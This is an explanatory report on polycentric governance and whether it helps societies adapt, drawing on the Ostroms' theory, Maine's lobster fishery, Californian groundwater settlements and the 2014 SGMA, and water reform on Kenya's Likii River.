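# Polycentric governance and the evidence on whether it improves adaptation

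## What polycentric governance is and how it is supposed to help societies adapt

Under polycentric governance, many bodies make decisions about the same territory or problem, and none of them commands all the others. These bodies include cities, water districts, states, national agencies, courts and sometimes groups of private users. Federal countries work partly this way, and so does much international cooperation. The term comes from political science, where Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed the idea from the early 1960s on. They held that such arrangements look disorderly but can still serve people well, sometimes better than a single authority would.

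Scholars of natural resources later added the claim that societies with many decision centres adapt better. Adaptation means a change in rules, behaviour or infrastructure that reduces harm or gains a benefit from changed conditions, such as a drought, a shrinking fish stock, a rising sea or a new technology. They argued that many centres can try different rules side by side, copy the ones that work and limit the damage from one another's mistakes.

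### Many centres under shared rules

The idea of polycentric governance began as a reply to critics of American city government. Reformers in the 1950s complained that a typical metropolitan area had too many governments, with counties, cities and special districts holding overlapping powers, and they wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) disputed this view in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*. They borrowed the name "Gargantua" for the single metropolitan government the reformers had in mind, and suspected that the overlapping governments were a working system that nobody had yet studied properly.

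Ostrom and colleagues wrote that "polycentric" "connotes many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". These centres form a system to the extent that they take one another into account. They may compete, sign contracts or cooperate, and they need some way to settle conflicts. Whether a given set of centres forms a system has to be established case by case, and Ostrom and colleagues declined to judge in advance whether many governments or one would perform better.

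Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, credited the term to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) contrasted two ways of organising a social task. In a directed order, a superior commands subordinates, while in a polycentric order many people or organisations act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Scientific research was one of Polanyi's models. *An Introduction to Polycentricity and Governance* (2019) also traces the term to botany, where a polycentric plant is one with several reproductive cells.

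Vincent Ostrom conceded in 1972 that the 1961 article had seriously neglected Polanyi's "general system of rules". Independent bodies can bargain and compete peacefully only if they share some laws, courts or agreements, known as overarching rules. Polycentric governance is therefore governance by several formally independent decision centres that have overlapping authority and adjust to one another under some shared rules. A decision centre is any body, official or not, that can make and change rules in its own sphere. Mutual adjustment means the ways centres respond to one another, including conflict and its settlement.

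Thiel (2017), in *The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges*, reviewed 36 papers on environmental governance and noted that many authors now include effective coordination in the definition of polycentric governance, while others think it does not belong there. If only well-coordinated systems count as polycentric, a researcher can explain away any failure by saying the system was not polycentric. Researchers can avoid this by judging how well the centres coordinate before looking at the outcomes.

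Polycentric governance contrasts most clearly with centralised governance, which Vincent Ostrom called monocentric and defined as a system in which one office or body has the final power to make, enforce and alter the law. Countries mix the two forms, and a mostly centralised state can contain polycentric parts.

Fragmented governance also has many centres, but they do not coordinate effectively. Ostrom and colleagues used smog as an example in their 1961 article. Pasadena suffered badly from smog, but the city covered only a small part of the area where it formed, and no other city in southern California could control it alone either. Smoke that drifts over a boundary is an externality, an effect of one centre's decision on people outside its jurisdiction. Ostrom and colleagues explained that cities acting separately would leave such a problem alone because a city that made its own firms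 pay for cleaner air would put them at a disadvantage against firms in neighbouring cities. Each city therefore excused its inaction by pointing to the others. Southern California's governance became less fragmented when counties set up air pollution control districts and the state government took on a growing role.

Decentralisation also differs from polycentric governance. It moves decisions to local bodies but doesn't specify how those bodies relate to one another. Carlisle (2018) points out in *Governing Complexity* that a ministry can hand tasks to districts but keep control of the results through money and reporting duties, so the districts are formally independent but not in practice. At the other extreme, local groups decide everything. Elinor Ostrom (1998) noted in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* that in such systems some groups never organise, local elites bend the rules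 to their own advantage, and other groups keep old rules long after better ones are within reach. Even a well-run village cannot protect a fish stock that migrates past its waters. A polycentric system keeps the local bodies and adds larger ones with their own authority, often including bodies that cross the usual boundaries, such as an agency for a river basin that spans several states.

Elinor Ostrom used Maine's lobster fishery to illustrate polycentric governance as a whole. Lobster fishers there belong to "harbor gangs", informal groups that each work from a single harbour. A gang decides who may join, and its members set traps only in its traditional territory. Intruders tend to find their gear destroyed. Because the gangs already limit the number of fishers, the state leaves that to them and focuses on protecting the breeding stock. It sets minimum and maximum sizes for lobsters that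 may be caught, and bans taking females that carry eggs or have a notch showing that they once did. When outside changes began to break down the gangs, the state divided the coast into zones with elected councils, which set trap limits and fishing times. The councils almost immediately formed an informal council of councils to handle problems larger than one zone. About six patrol officers on the water were enough to police 6,800 lobster fishers along with the state's other fisheries.

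### From cheaper services to better adaptation

The 1961 article was mainly about the efficient supply of public services. Its main example was the Lakewood Plan, under which small cities in Los Angeles County bought services from the county, neighbouring cities or private firms. The county sold policing by the unit, priced as one patrol car on continuous duty plus its support staff. A city that disliked the service could look for another supplier, and Ostrom and colleagues expected this pressure to improve the whole system.

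The Ostroms and their colleagues studied California's water industry in the 1960s, then tested the theory on American police departments in the 1970s. According to Carlisle's summary, metropolitan areas with many departments regularly did better than more centralised ones on efficiency and on measures such as responsiveness. The police studies measured the quality of a service, not adaptation.

Adaptation became part of the argument about polycentric governance when Elinor Ostrom turned to fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. These are common-pool resources, which means it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Their conditions change constantly, so it mattered whether the people in charge could change their rules in time. She borrowed from the computer scientist John Holland the idea of a complex adaptive system, in which many agents change their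 own rules as they gain experience and nobody directs the whole system. The claim that such systems adapt well rests on four mechanisms.

Polycentric governance is supposed to help societies adapt partly by fitting rules to local conditions. Fishers notice when the size or mix of their catch changes, and irrigators can see whether a water rotation suits the crops in each field. Elinor Ostrom argued that users with this knowledge write better rules for their own resource than any general code could provide. They also tend to choose rules that are easy to monitor, because they have to do the monitoring themselves. Distant officials can miss even major local facts. In Nepal's Chitwan valley, Asian Development Bank engineers recommended a large loan for an irrigation dam without noticing that farmers there already ran 85 irrigation systems, which gave most of them three irrigated crops a year.

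Ostrom's best numerical evidence for local rule-making also came from Nepal. W. F. Lam studied more than 100 irrigation systems there and found that crude systems of mud, rock and timber run by farmers had higher yields than concrete and iron systems run by national agencies. Ostrom admitted that researchers could not trace the advantage to any particular rule. The comparison shows that farmers can manage water well, but because it covers only one point in time, it does not show whether they change their rules faster than an agency when the rains fail.

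Polycentric governance is also supposed to help societies adapt by letting authorities experiment in parallel. Ostrom argued that there are too many possible combinations of rules for anyone to analyse them all, so every rule change is an experiment that may fail. She described any situation of shared use by seven components, including who takes part, what they may do, what they know and what they gain or lose. Even with only five possible rule changes for each component, there are 5<sup>7</sup>, or 78,125, combinations (her paper prints 75,525), without counting differences between resources such as lakes. A single authority has to run each experiment on every resource in its jurisdiction at once, and it tends to correct mistakes slowly. Several authorities can run different experiments at the same time and compare the results.

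A local body can learn from an experiment elsewhere only if it hears about it. Local bodies with no contact must each repeat the others' failures. In a polycentric system, larger bodies that overlap with many small ones can share information among them, associations of local bodies can speed this up, and people who migrate or trade bring knowledge of other places' rules with them. Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to others policy diffusion. It works poorly where effects take decades to appear, as in a forest, or where a government changes its rules so often that it learns little from each change. A government may also hold back and leave the burden of experimenting to others.

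The last mechanism is redundancy, where more than one body can do a task, so that if one fails, they don't all fail. In Maine in the late 1920s, lobster stocks were very low and compliance had apparently collapsed in many harbours. The state backed up the gangs' own enforcement by intervening, and even threatened to close the fishery. Redundancy can also exist between neighbours at the same level with different rules, and Ostrom's fishery calculation concerns that form.

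### The conditions, and the usual objections

Having many centres does not by itself produce these benefits. Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby searched the literature for the conditions under which scholars expect them and organised the results into a model, which they later published as an article. The model links each of two defining attributes and seven "enabling conditions" to three advantages: adaptive capacity, rules that fit the problem well, and protection through redundancy. Adaptive capacity is the ability to change the rules, and if necessary the structure of the system, in response to past or expected change.

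| Carlisle and Gruby's model | Adaptive capacity | Fit | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute: several overlapping centres with some autonomy | yes | yes | yes |
| Attribute: the centres take account of one another | yes | yes | |
| The centres use different rules | yes | yes | yes |
| The centres exist at different levels and across political boundaries | | yes | yes |
| Their authority covers the full extent of the problem | | yes | |
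| General rules and norms bind everyone in the system | yes | | |
| The centres have forums or other links for deliberation and learning | yes | yes | |
| People can hold decision-makers to account | yes | | |
| Formal and informal ways exist to settle conflicts | yes | | |

The table lists expectations that, as Carlisle and Gruby say, nobody had tested as a set. They could not tell which conditions are necessary and which only help, found little guidance on how much autonomy is enough, and warned that a system could meet every condition and still perform badly. Two of the conditions also conflict, because centres that meet and learn from one another may all settle on the same policy, which would remove the variety that further learning depends on.

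In the Northern Reef of Palau, an island nation in the western Pacific, communities once governed their own fishing. State and national governments, scientists and conservation groups later joined in, making the system polycentric by the model's criteria. Carlisle interviewed 103 people for a study of the system and found that it did not fully deliver the predicted advantages, partly because the higher levels of government had gained their role at the expense of local autonomy and the authority of traditional chiefs.

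There are four standard objections to polycentric governance. First, having many centres means high transaction costs, which are the time, money and effort spent on negotiating, coordinating and enforcing decisions. Second, where agreement must be nearly unanimous, any participant can block a change that the rest want. Third, it becomes less clear who is accountable. In a study of infectious disease control in South Africa's Eastern Cape that Carlisle cites, several bodies had the same duties, so citizens did not know whom to blame and officials could leave the work to one another. Fourth, powerful interests can capture the forums in which the centres meet, although some scholars reply that many levels of government are harder to capture than one.

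### Three regulators on one coast

Elinor Ostrom illustrated the case for redundancy with a row of inshore fisheries along a coast, where any policy change has a 1/10 probability of failing. If one agency regulates the whole coast, one change in ten fails everywhere. If three independent authorities divide the coast among them, each still fails one time in ten, but the probability that all three fail together is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 0.001. More authorities would lower it further. Ostrom added that the true failure rate is unknowable and that the argument does not depend on the figure of 1/10. However, the argument requires the fisheries to be "relatively separable".

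Ostrom's calculation ends there. The figures below are this report's own calculations, which apply elementary probability to the same example to find its limits.

| Share of the coast where the policy fails | Probability with one regulator | Probability with three independent regulators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.729 |
| One third | 0 | 0.243 |
| Two thirds | 0 | 0.027 |
| All of it | 0.100 | 0.001 |
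| Expected share | 10% | 10% |

Dividing the coast among three regulators does not change the expected share that fails, which is 10% under either arrangement. It makes collapse of the whole coast rarer and local failures more frequent. This is an improvement if the collapse of the whole coast is more than three times as bad as the collapse of one third, for instance because no healthy stock remains from which the fish can recover. If losses just add up, division has no benefit on average. However, the table covers only one round of policy-making. If the regulators copy one another's successes, the failure rate could fall in later rounds, so the case for adaptation rests more on learning than on redundancy.

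The next weak point is the assumption that regulators fail independently. Three regulators may rely on the same faulty survey of the stock, hire the same advisers or face the same heatwave. Suppose that with probability 0.2 a shared cause decides the outcome for all three, in which case they fail together one time in ten, and that otherwise they succeed or fail independently. The probability of joint failure is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0208. That is about 21 times the figure for full independence, but about a fifth of the risk under a single regulator. Adding more regulators could not bring it below 0.02. Copying makes the problem worse, because regulators that adopt the same successful rule also share any hidden flaw in it.

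Separability matters most. If the fish of the whole coast breed in all three territories, and a failure in any one of them ruins the stock for everybody, the coast is safe only if all three policies succeed. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The risk of ruin is therefore 0.271, compared with 0.1 under one regulator, and it would be 0.651 under ten. This is a weakest-link problem, in which safety depends on the least careful participant. For three regulators to be as safe as one, each would have to cut its own failure rate from 10% to about 3.5%. Dividing authority therefore endangers a connected stock, although it protects separate fisheries, so a judgement about polycentric governance has to begin with how harm spreads.

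### What a study of adaptation can measure

Researchers who report that a system "adapted" may have observed any of four things, which the lobster fishery can illustrate.

- A change of rules: a government or a group of users adopts a new law, plan or limit. Maine's creation of zone councils was such a change.
- Rated adaptive capacity: experts or participants judge how able a system is to change, usually by scoring it. A panel might give the zone councils high marks for their links with one another.
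- Adaptive action: people behave differently or build something. Fishers set fewer traps, or return notched females to the sea.
- The physical or social result: the stock grows, incomes hold up, fewer people come to harm.

Evidence of one kind does not establish the others. A council can pass a trap limit that everyone ignores, and a system with excellent ratings may never have faced a serious shock. People care most about results, but these are the hardest to attribute to a form of governance because weather, prices and luck also affect them. After the state of Maine intervened at the end of the 1920s, compliance improved, and by the late 1930s the lobster stocks had rebounded. Elinor Ostrom, whose views this story favored, noted that the two were only correlated.

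## Californian groundwater, from local settlements to a statewide law

California's water users gave the Ostroms one of their first cases of polycentric governance, and they left fuller records than Maine's lobster fishers did. Many of them pump groundwater from basins of sand and gravel. Such a basin is a common-pool resource, like a fishery, so a user who pumps less leaves more for the neighbours.

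In *Public Entrepreneurship*, Elinor Ostrom (1965) followed the users of West Basin, on the Los Angeles coast, from 1945 to 1963 as they tried to escape this trap. West Basin is the last of three connected basins. Water sinks into the ground in the San Gabriel Valley, moves seaward through Central Basin and seeps across a fault into West Basin. If wells near the shore draw the groundwater below sea level, seawater flows in, and a basin filled with it is of little use.

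### The race to pump in West Basin

From the 1930s on, West Basin's users regularly pumped out more fresh water than flowed in. They pumped more than 75,000 acre-feet in 1945 (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), while by the later 1940s the basin received close to 30,000 acre-feet of fresh water a year. Seawater filled most of the gap, with about 400,000 acre-feet entering between 1932 and 1945. In the mid-1940s the well water was so salty that the grass in schoolyards and parks died.

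Nobody knew how much groundwater users were pumping in total, and no user had a good reason to stop pumping alone. Even in the early 1960s, pumping an acre-foot cost about $10, while an acre-foot from the Colorado River cost $30. Users also feared that somebody would challenge their right to pump, so they pumped more to strengthen their legal claims and kept quiet about the falling water levels in their wells.

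In 1945 the main users formed the West Basin Water Association, where they could compare what they knew. Members paid dues and voted in proportion to the water they pumped. Ten oil companies were the largest group, taking 36% of the groundwater, followed by private water companies.

The members would not cut their pumping until they had another source, so they proposed a public district to import water from the Colorado River. The first attempt failed because inland communities, which the salt had not yet reached, did not want to pay property taxes to help the coastal towns. The coastal areas formed a smaller district in 1947, and within two years the inland areas asked to join.

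### Limits, a watermaster and a wall of fresh water

Two water companies and a city sued the other known pumpers in October 1945. The court asked the state's Department of Public Works to act as referee and establish the facts, which took until 1952. The referee put the "safe yield", the amount users could take each year without depleting the basin, at 30,000 acre-feet. By then, pumping had reached 90,000 acre-feet a year, and most large producers opposed the two-thirds cut needed to bring it down to the safe yield.

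A committee of the association negotiated for three more years. In 1955, 46 producers who did over 75% of the pumping agreed to cut their pumping by a quarter. They could trade their quotas through an exchange pool, so a user who could not easily switch to imported water could buy an allowance from one who could. A state agency became the watermaster, which measures what each party pumps and reports violations to the court. The city of Hawthorne refused to sign and pumped more. The court's final judgment in August 1961 divided 64,000 acre-feet among 99 parties based on their past use. Hawthorne appealed and lost.

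| Period | Groundwater pumped per year (acre-feet) | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | over 52,000 | No limits |
| 1945 | over 75,000 | Association formed, lawsuit filed |
| 1952 | 90,000 | Referee recommends 30,000 |
| 1955–1961 | 64,000–67,000 | Interim agreement |
| 1963 | 59,000 | Final judgment in force |

These limits slowed the seawater but did not stop it. Engineers suggested injecting fresh water into a line of wells along the coast to build an underground ridge of water that would hold back the sea. The county's flood control district tested this at Manhattan Beach, and in 1951 the state provided $750,000 for a trial along one mile of shore. The trial worked, but a barrier along the full eleven-mile western front would cost $5 million to build and $500,000 a year to run, not including the cost of the water.

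The users then argued over who should pay. Private water companies wanted a property tax, since cheap groundwater had raised the value of the land, while many cities wanted a charge on pumping, which would fall mainly on the large users. Central Basin would benefit from the barrier without paying, and heavier pumping there reduced the flow into West Basin. Because of these externalities, West Basin was too small a unit to manage alone. A committee of water managers drafted a law for a new type of public body, and the legislature passed it in 1955. Four years later the two basins formed a joint replenishment district. A charge on pumping in both basins pays for the water that the district puts back into the ground, and a small property tax paid for building the barrier.

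Ostrom's figures cover both adaptive action and physical results. Water levels rose by five to ten feet across most of the basin in the first year of the interim agreement, then stayed fairly steady. The salt front kept advancing, but more slowly. However, this is a before-and-after comparison of a single basin, and imported water arrived in the same years. By 1963, imports supplied 196,000 of the 255,000 acre-feet the area used. Ostrom also concluded that the programme had reached its physical goals, but not at the lowest possible cost, because pumpers still did not bear the full social cost of their pumping.

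Blomquist and Ostrom (1985), in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, later extended the record to about 30 years after the programmes began. They reported from statistical tests that users had cut their pumping to the safe yield and that seawater had done no further harm to water quality. However, the pumping rights in the 1961 judgment add up to more than twice what the referee had called safe, so the basin's balance must owe a good deal to the water that the replenishment district buys, as well as to users' restraint.

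Their explanation of the bargain is more useful than the tests. They started from an economic model by Lewis and Cowens in which fishers conserve a stock with no institutions at all, because each threatens to overfish for ever if anyone else does. The model works only if the users know everything about the resource, communicate freely, are identical, can deter cheating by retaliation and can monitor one another perfectly. An oil refinery and a vegetable farmer above a basin of unknown size met none of these conditions. In West Basin, institutions supplied rough substitutes:

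- The court's referee established how much water there was and who took it.
- The association gave users a place to talk.
- Costs in proportion to pumping made the burden acceptable to users of very different sizes.
- The agreement took effect only if 80% of the parties signed, so nobody risked saving water for neighbours who carried on as before. The court could then enforce it.
- The watermaster did the monitoring, and the state paid a third of the cost.

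### Eight basins and seven kinds of settlement

West Basin was one of a series of basins whose users copied earlier examples, beginning with the Raymond Basin. The political scientist William Blomquist (1992) compared eight basins, most of them under greater Los Angeles, in *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California*. In the Raymond Basin, Pasadena took all the other pumpers to court. The judge treated every pumper's right as equal in priority and reduced all the rights together until their total matched the safe yield. California's Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 1949 (Blomquist 2017), giving users elsewhere a method to copy.

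| Basin | Limits on pumping | Features of the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Raymond | Judgment of 1945 | Pumpers' own management board, no basin-wide replenishment |
| West | Judgment of 1961 | Charge on pumping, replenishment, seawater barrier |
| Central | Judgment of 1965 | Shares West Basin's replenishment district |
| Main San Gabriel | Judgment of 1973 | Pumpers and water districts reset the total every year |
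| Chino | Judgment of 1978 | Three pools of users with different kinds of rights |
| Upper Los Angeles River | Judgment of 1979 | Rights that users cannot sell |
| Orange County | None | Charge on pumping pays for imported water, seawater barrier |
| Mojave River | Attempt failed after ten years | No settlement |

The users changed what they copied. Orange County's water district modified West Basin's barrier design and set no pumping limits. Chino's users had to find a new way to divide rights after the Supreme Court cast doubt on the Raymond method in 1975. Disputes between basins also spread the practice upstream. Central Basin's users sued the pumpers of the San Gabriel Valley, who agreed in 1965 to guarantee a minimum flow of water and later limited their own pumping.

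Blomquist judged the seven managed basins on compliance, effectiveness, two kinds of efficiency, two kinds of fairness and adaptability, and rated them highly on nearly every criterion. All had halted the depletion of their water. No user had yet incurred a penalty for breaking the rules, even where the rules were almost 50 years old. Blomquist attributed this to users having designed the rules themselves. These are one expert's ratings, and they exclude the Mojave, which had no programme to rate. Because the comparison covers only basins that reached a settlement, it does not show how often users fail to reach one.

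Orange County is the most informative of the eight basins because it achieved the same physical result by different means. Its users may pump as much as they like, but they pay for the water that replaces the excess. Elinor Ostrom later recalled that a fellow student, Louis Weschler, had studied a basin next to West Basin that had different institutions, and that seawater had ruined neither basin. Orange County also kept the most small pumpers, while lawsuits elsewhere drove many out. Its management cost the most per acre-foot, and Raymond Basin's cost the least.

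### Why most basins did not follow

Outside southern California, few users copied these settlements. *The role of adjudications in groundwater governance and management* (Maven's Notebook, 2017) reports that 127 basins still had to bring their groundwater under management when the state required it.

Transaction costs explain much of this. West Basin's lawsuit took sixteen years, six of them before anyone knew the facts, although only 46 producers did most of the pumping. Those producers could also switch to Colorado River water, and they could taste the salt that threatened their supply. The farming basins of the San Joaquin Valley have far more pumpers. Two of them, Tule and Tulare Lake, have about 3,360 even without the smallest ones, according to the State Water Board's *Delta-Mendota Subbasin exits state intervention, returns to DWR oversight*. The valley is also inland, so its users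 don't face the seawater intrusion that pushed West Basin's producers to negotiate.

Going to court remains slow. A suit over the Las Posas Basin began in 2018, and an appeal court upheld the judgment only in 2026. JD Supra's *Second District Court of Appeal Affirms Judgment* counts lawsuits over five other basins since that suit began. Users in one basin, Borrego Springs, settled quickly, but the other four cases are still in progress.

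The Mojave case suggests that rushing a settlement does not help. A water agency, some upstream pumpers and their lawyers tried to apply the Raymond formula before imported water arrived, and after ten years they had produced mainly ill will. Blomquist traced most of the failures in the eight basins to either imposing a ready-made formula or pressing ahead before users agreed that they had a problem.

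Californians did not want the state to take over either. In *Rewriting Groundwater Law*, Smith (1984) examined why a ballot initiative against excessive pumping had failed. Blomquist also opposed a single statewide programme. He argued that no such programme could suit every basin, and that a "comprehensive" plan assumed people already knew everything about managing groundwater.

### The Act of 2014

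The Sustainable Groundwater Management Act (SGMA) of 2014 combines local rule-making with state oversight. Each basin's agencies must adopt a plan for sustainable use, and they may meter wells, allocate pumping and charge fees. The Department of Water Resources (DWR) reviews the plans. If it finds one inadequate, the State Water Board can put the basin on probation. Most pumpers must then report what they take and pay the state $300 per well and $20 per acre-foot. If the local agencies still fail, the board can write an interim plan itself.

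Seven basins have reached the State Water Board. Four of them (Chowchilla, Kaweah, Kern County and Delta-Mendota) had returned to ordinary review by 20 May 2026, according to the board's *Water Board LegCon SGMA Update* (2026). Tulare Lake and Tule were on probation, and the board was still considering Pleasant Valley.

Governance in Delta-Mendota was fragmented at first, with 23 agencies (State Water Board, *Board staff recommends Delta-Mendota Subbasin return to DWR oversight under SGMA*, 2026) dividing one connected basin among six plans. DWR rejected all six in March 2023. By July 2024 the agencies had adopted a single plan, and the State Water Board's staff decided probation was unnecessary.

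Agri-Pulse's *Chowchilla subbasin avoids probation* reports that DWR had objected to Chowchilla's pumping thresholds and its weak measures against subsidence, the sinking of land as water leaves the ground below it. Kaweah's agencies won their release with a plan that, according to the State Water Board, sets limits on falling water levels that better protect household wells and promises emergency drinking water and replacement wells to people whose wells run dry. The release spared Kaweah landowners the state's fees and metering rules, according to the public radio station KVPR (2025).

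In April 2024, Tulare Lake became the first basin that the State Water Board put on probation. The Kings County Farm Bureau sued the next month, aiming to prove that the board had overstepped its authority (Solis, 2026, *Kings County judge considering whether to advance groundwater lawsuit*). According to the board's *Tulare Lake Subbasin Updates* (2026), a trial court froze all of the board's work in the basin in September 2024, and an appeal court later reversed the order. As a result, the first pumping reports were not due until May 2026, two years after probation began. On 12 August 2026, the trial court again stopped the board from enforcing probation, but only in the territories of two local agencies. Probation continues in the rest of the basin.

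The Tule subbasin raises the problem of how to treat careful agencies that have careless neighbours. The State Water Board says sinking land there has done nearly half a billion dollars of damage to the Friant-Kern Canal. Eight of the basin's agencies asked for exemptions as "good actors", which would have freed their landowners from the state's reports and fees. The board refused in April 2026, according to the California Farm Bureau's *State Water Board Denies Tule Subbasin Relief Request* (2026). So pumpers under a careful agency stay on probation with everyone else. Groundwater crosses agency boundaries, and the refusal gives careful agencies a reason to press the others, though it may seem harsh.

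Nearly all of this evidence concerns a change of rules. DWR and the board decide whether a plan is good enough, but water levels in wells can keep falling for years under a good plan. There are some signs of adaptive action. *East Turlock Farmers Are Cutting Groundwater Use Under SGMA* (2026), from the farm advocacy site Save US Farms, reports that one local agency beat its pumping target for 2025, though its farmers still face a 40% cut over the next 16 years. The Act has not yet produced a physical record to compare with West Basin's, and a few wet or dry winters could mask its effect on water levels for some time.

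### Local rules and outside force

West Basin's users made the main choices in their settlement. They rejected the referee's proposed cut in pumping and agreed on a smaller one, invented the exchange pool, and decided who should pay for the barrier. A distant regulator would probably have chosen differently, and the users might then have complied less willingly.

Yet outside authorities kept the bargain from collapsing at each point where it could have. The court's referee supplied the facts, and the judgment bound Hawthorne, which no voluntary agreement could have done. The legislature created the legal form for the replenishment district, and the state paid for the barrier trial. None of the seven successful basins relied on voluntary agreement alone. Even Orange County's users needed a public district with the power to tax. These courts and statutes are the system's overarching rules,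 and they played an active part in governing groundwater.

The 2014 Act supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Delta-Mendota's agencies merged their six plans only after the state had rejected them. They might have done so anyway, and no comparable group of basins was free of the threat of state intervention, so nobody can measure its effect. But most basins had been free to organise themselves for decades and had not done so. Outside force seems to have largely determined whether users acted and whether their agreements held, while local rule-making determined what the agreements contained and helped to make them tolerable. This is compatible with Blomquist's case against a uniform state programme, but not with the hope that users will organise in time if the state leaves them alone.

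## Water reform on Mount Kenya

California's groundwater settlements grew out of decades of lawsuits and bargaining. Kenya's parliament tried to create a comparable arrangement for rivers with a single law, the Water Act of 2002. The rivers of Mount Kenya run low in two dry seasons a year. Their users' experience helps show whether a government can create polycentric governance through reform.

Rivers are harder to share than groundwater in one respect. Pumpers who drain a basin lower the water in their own wells along with everyone else's, but a farmer who takes too much from a river harms only the people downstream, who cannot do the same in return. Downstream users therefore need help from an authority over the whole river.

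### An unequal river

The Likii River drains 174 square kilometres on the north-western slopes of Mount Kenya, where about 60,000 people live. Kemerink, Ngao Munyao and colleagues (2016), in *Why infrastructure still matters*, interviewed 35 small farmers and four large water users there between October 2010 and January 2011. British settlers had taken the land in the early 1900s and obtained rights to divert the river. After independence in 1963, most settlers sold their land to companies, which resold it to subsistence farmers in plots of 0.8 hectares. The authorities then declared the settlers' water permits void, so these farmers had no right to water. Two estates stayed whole, and the companies that bought them to grow flowers for export also got their water rights and waterworks.

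The small farmers dug channels together. From the late 1970s they formed groups that could apply for provisional water rights, and foreign donors often paid for their pipes. By 2010, nine of these groups drew water from the Likii River. Four large users (the two flower farms, a water utility and a wildlife conservancy) took about 46% of the water drawn from the river. Its three tributaries had a combined mean flow of 1.4 cubic metres per second, but the mean flow below their confluence was only 0.14. Seepage and evaporation may explain part of the loss, but downstream farmers had good reason to watch those upstream.

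### What the Act created

After independence, Kenya's government controlled water centrally in order to raise farm output. By the 1980s this system was in disarray and conflicts over water were common, according to Baldwin, Washington-Ottombre and colleagues (2016), in *Polycentric Governance and Irrigation Reform in Kenya*. In 1997 a group of water users, with advice from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), founded an association to prevent such conflicts. It worked well enough for the national government to take notice, and the Water Act of 2002 gave bodies at three levels a place in law:

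- A community water project is a group of neighbours who share an intake and pipes. It can hold a permit if two-thirds of the people who own or occupy the land agree.
- A river association, officially a Water Resource Users Association, covers a whole catchment, the area that drains into one river. It comments on every permit application there.
- The Water Resources Management Authority, a national agency with regional and local offices, approves permits, usually for five years, and charges for water.

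The river associations grew out of a local experiment, but other parts of the reform came from abroad. Kemerink and colleagues point out that the permits, fees and user forums closely resemble reforms in other countries, and that the World Bank and foreign aid agencies supported Kenya's reform with money and advice. The Water Act of 2016 replaced the Water Resources Management Authority with the Water Resources Authority, and kept the river associations as community bodies for managing water jointly and settling conflicts over it.

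### Three locks on a valve

A research programme funded by the Swiss government and one of the flower farmers organised the Likii association in 2001, shortly before the Act, because conflict between upstream and downstream users seemed close. They copied much of its constitution from the association on a neighbouring river, a small case of policy diffusion.

In dry spells the association rations the river. It has divided the Likii into four sections, each with its own users and timetable of turns. The intake valve of each community project sits in a chamber with three locks, one each for the project, the river association and the Authority's local office. Nobody can open or close the valve unless all three are present. Each party is therefore a veto point, able to block a change alone. This protects both sides, because an upstream project cannot take water out of turn and nobody else can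 shut its valve during its turn.

The locks do not restrict everyone equally, because large users have self-regulating intakes. The locks also do not affect how a project's members share the water once it is in their pipes.

Rationing is adaptive action, because people take less water when the river is low. *Collective action in a polycentric water governance system* (2018) attributes cooperation among Kenyan irrigators partly to the incentives created by regulations and formal ways of settling disputes. Shared membership in a river association also lets irrigators exchange information and build trust over time. Baldwin and colleagues, who used archives and field research, conclude that polycentric governance suits Kenya's variable conditions and its agencies' resources better than central control did. This conclusion is closer to a rating of adaptive capacity than to a measured gain in water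 or harvests. Conflicts during shortages appear to have become less common since the reform.

### Paying more for less

The new system disadvantaged many small farmers on the Likii. Five large users held five of the ten seats on the association's management committee, and the nine community projects shared the other five. The flower farmer who had helped found the association became its secretary. Herders and individual small irrigators could not join.

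The association also decided not to recommend permits for individual small farmers who wanted river water. They had to join a community project, while large users could still apply on their own. The ministry supported this because groups were easier to administer. Six of the nine projects grew, and total membership rose from 1,334 at their founding to 2,562. Yet by 2011 none of them had enlarged its intake or built the 90-day reservoir the law required. The Authority gave three of them permits anyway, which brought in fees but weakened the members' case for demanding a reservoir from their leaders.

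Joining a project could also make farmers liable for water charges. A user who takes less than 50 cubic metres a day pays the Authority nothing, but a project's members share a permit, and their water is counted together. For example, 25 farmers who each take 10 cubic metres a day would owe nothing separately, but as a project they would owe 125 Kenyan shillings a day for 250 cubic metres, at the official rate of 0.5 shillings per cubic metre. Each farmer's share would be 5 shillings a day, or about €14 a year at the 2011 exchange rate. The projects' own membership fees were a much heavier burden, at €220 to €750 per connection in a country with an average output per person of about €1,255.

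In return, members could irrigate an average of 0.1 hectares in the rainy season, and only 24% of the farmers in the study could irrigate in the dry season. Some farmers who stayed outside the projects, and who had a pump and a plot beside the river, irrigated 0.8 hectares all year and sold part of the harvest, although the Act had made their pumping illegal and officials confiscated pumps when the river was low. Kemerink and colleagues treat this as evidence against the logic of the reform. However, pumping during a drought leaves less water for people downstream, so these harvests do not show that the river would support more people without the rules.

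The Likii figures on irrigated land are social results, but they cover only one point in time, and the study has no matching figures from before the reform. They show who fared badly more clearly than why. Kemerink and colleagues blame infrastructure as well as rules. The flower farms could store up to 160,000 cubic metres of water, whereas a typical community tank held about 200 and three projects had no tank. Kemerink and colleagues recommend that the state invest directly in infrastructure for small farmers, since taking part in a forum does not in itself supply them with water.

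### River committees in Tanzania

In the Kikuletwa catchment in neighbouring Tanzania, water users had built much of a polycentric system before the reformers arrived. Farmers ran their own irrigation channels, and seven river committees divided water and settled disputes between groups of users, large and small. In *Understanding the Emergence and Functioning of River Committees in a Catchment*, Komakech and Van Der Zaag (2011) found that users had pieced such committees together from existing customs. The best of them largely met five of the eight design principles that Elinor Ostrom had drawn from long-lasting commons institutions. *The role of statutory and local rules in allocating water* (Komakech, Condon and van der Zaag) reports that even large irrigators on the Nduruma River had to follow the local rules, although the state had its own permit system.

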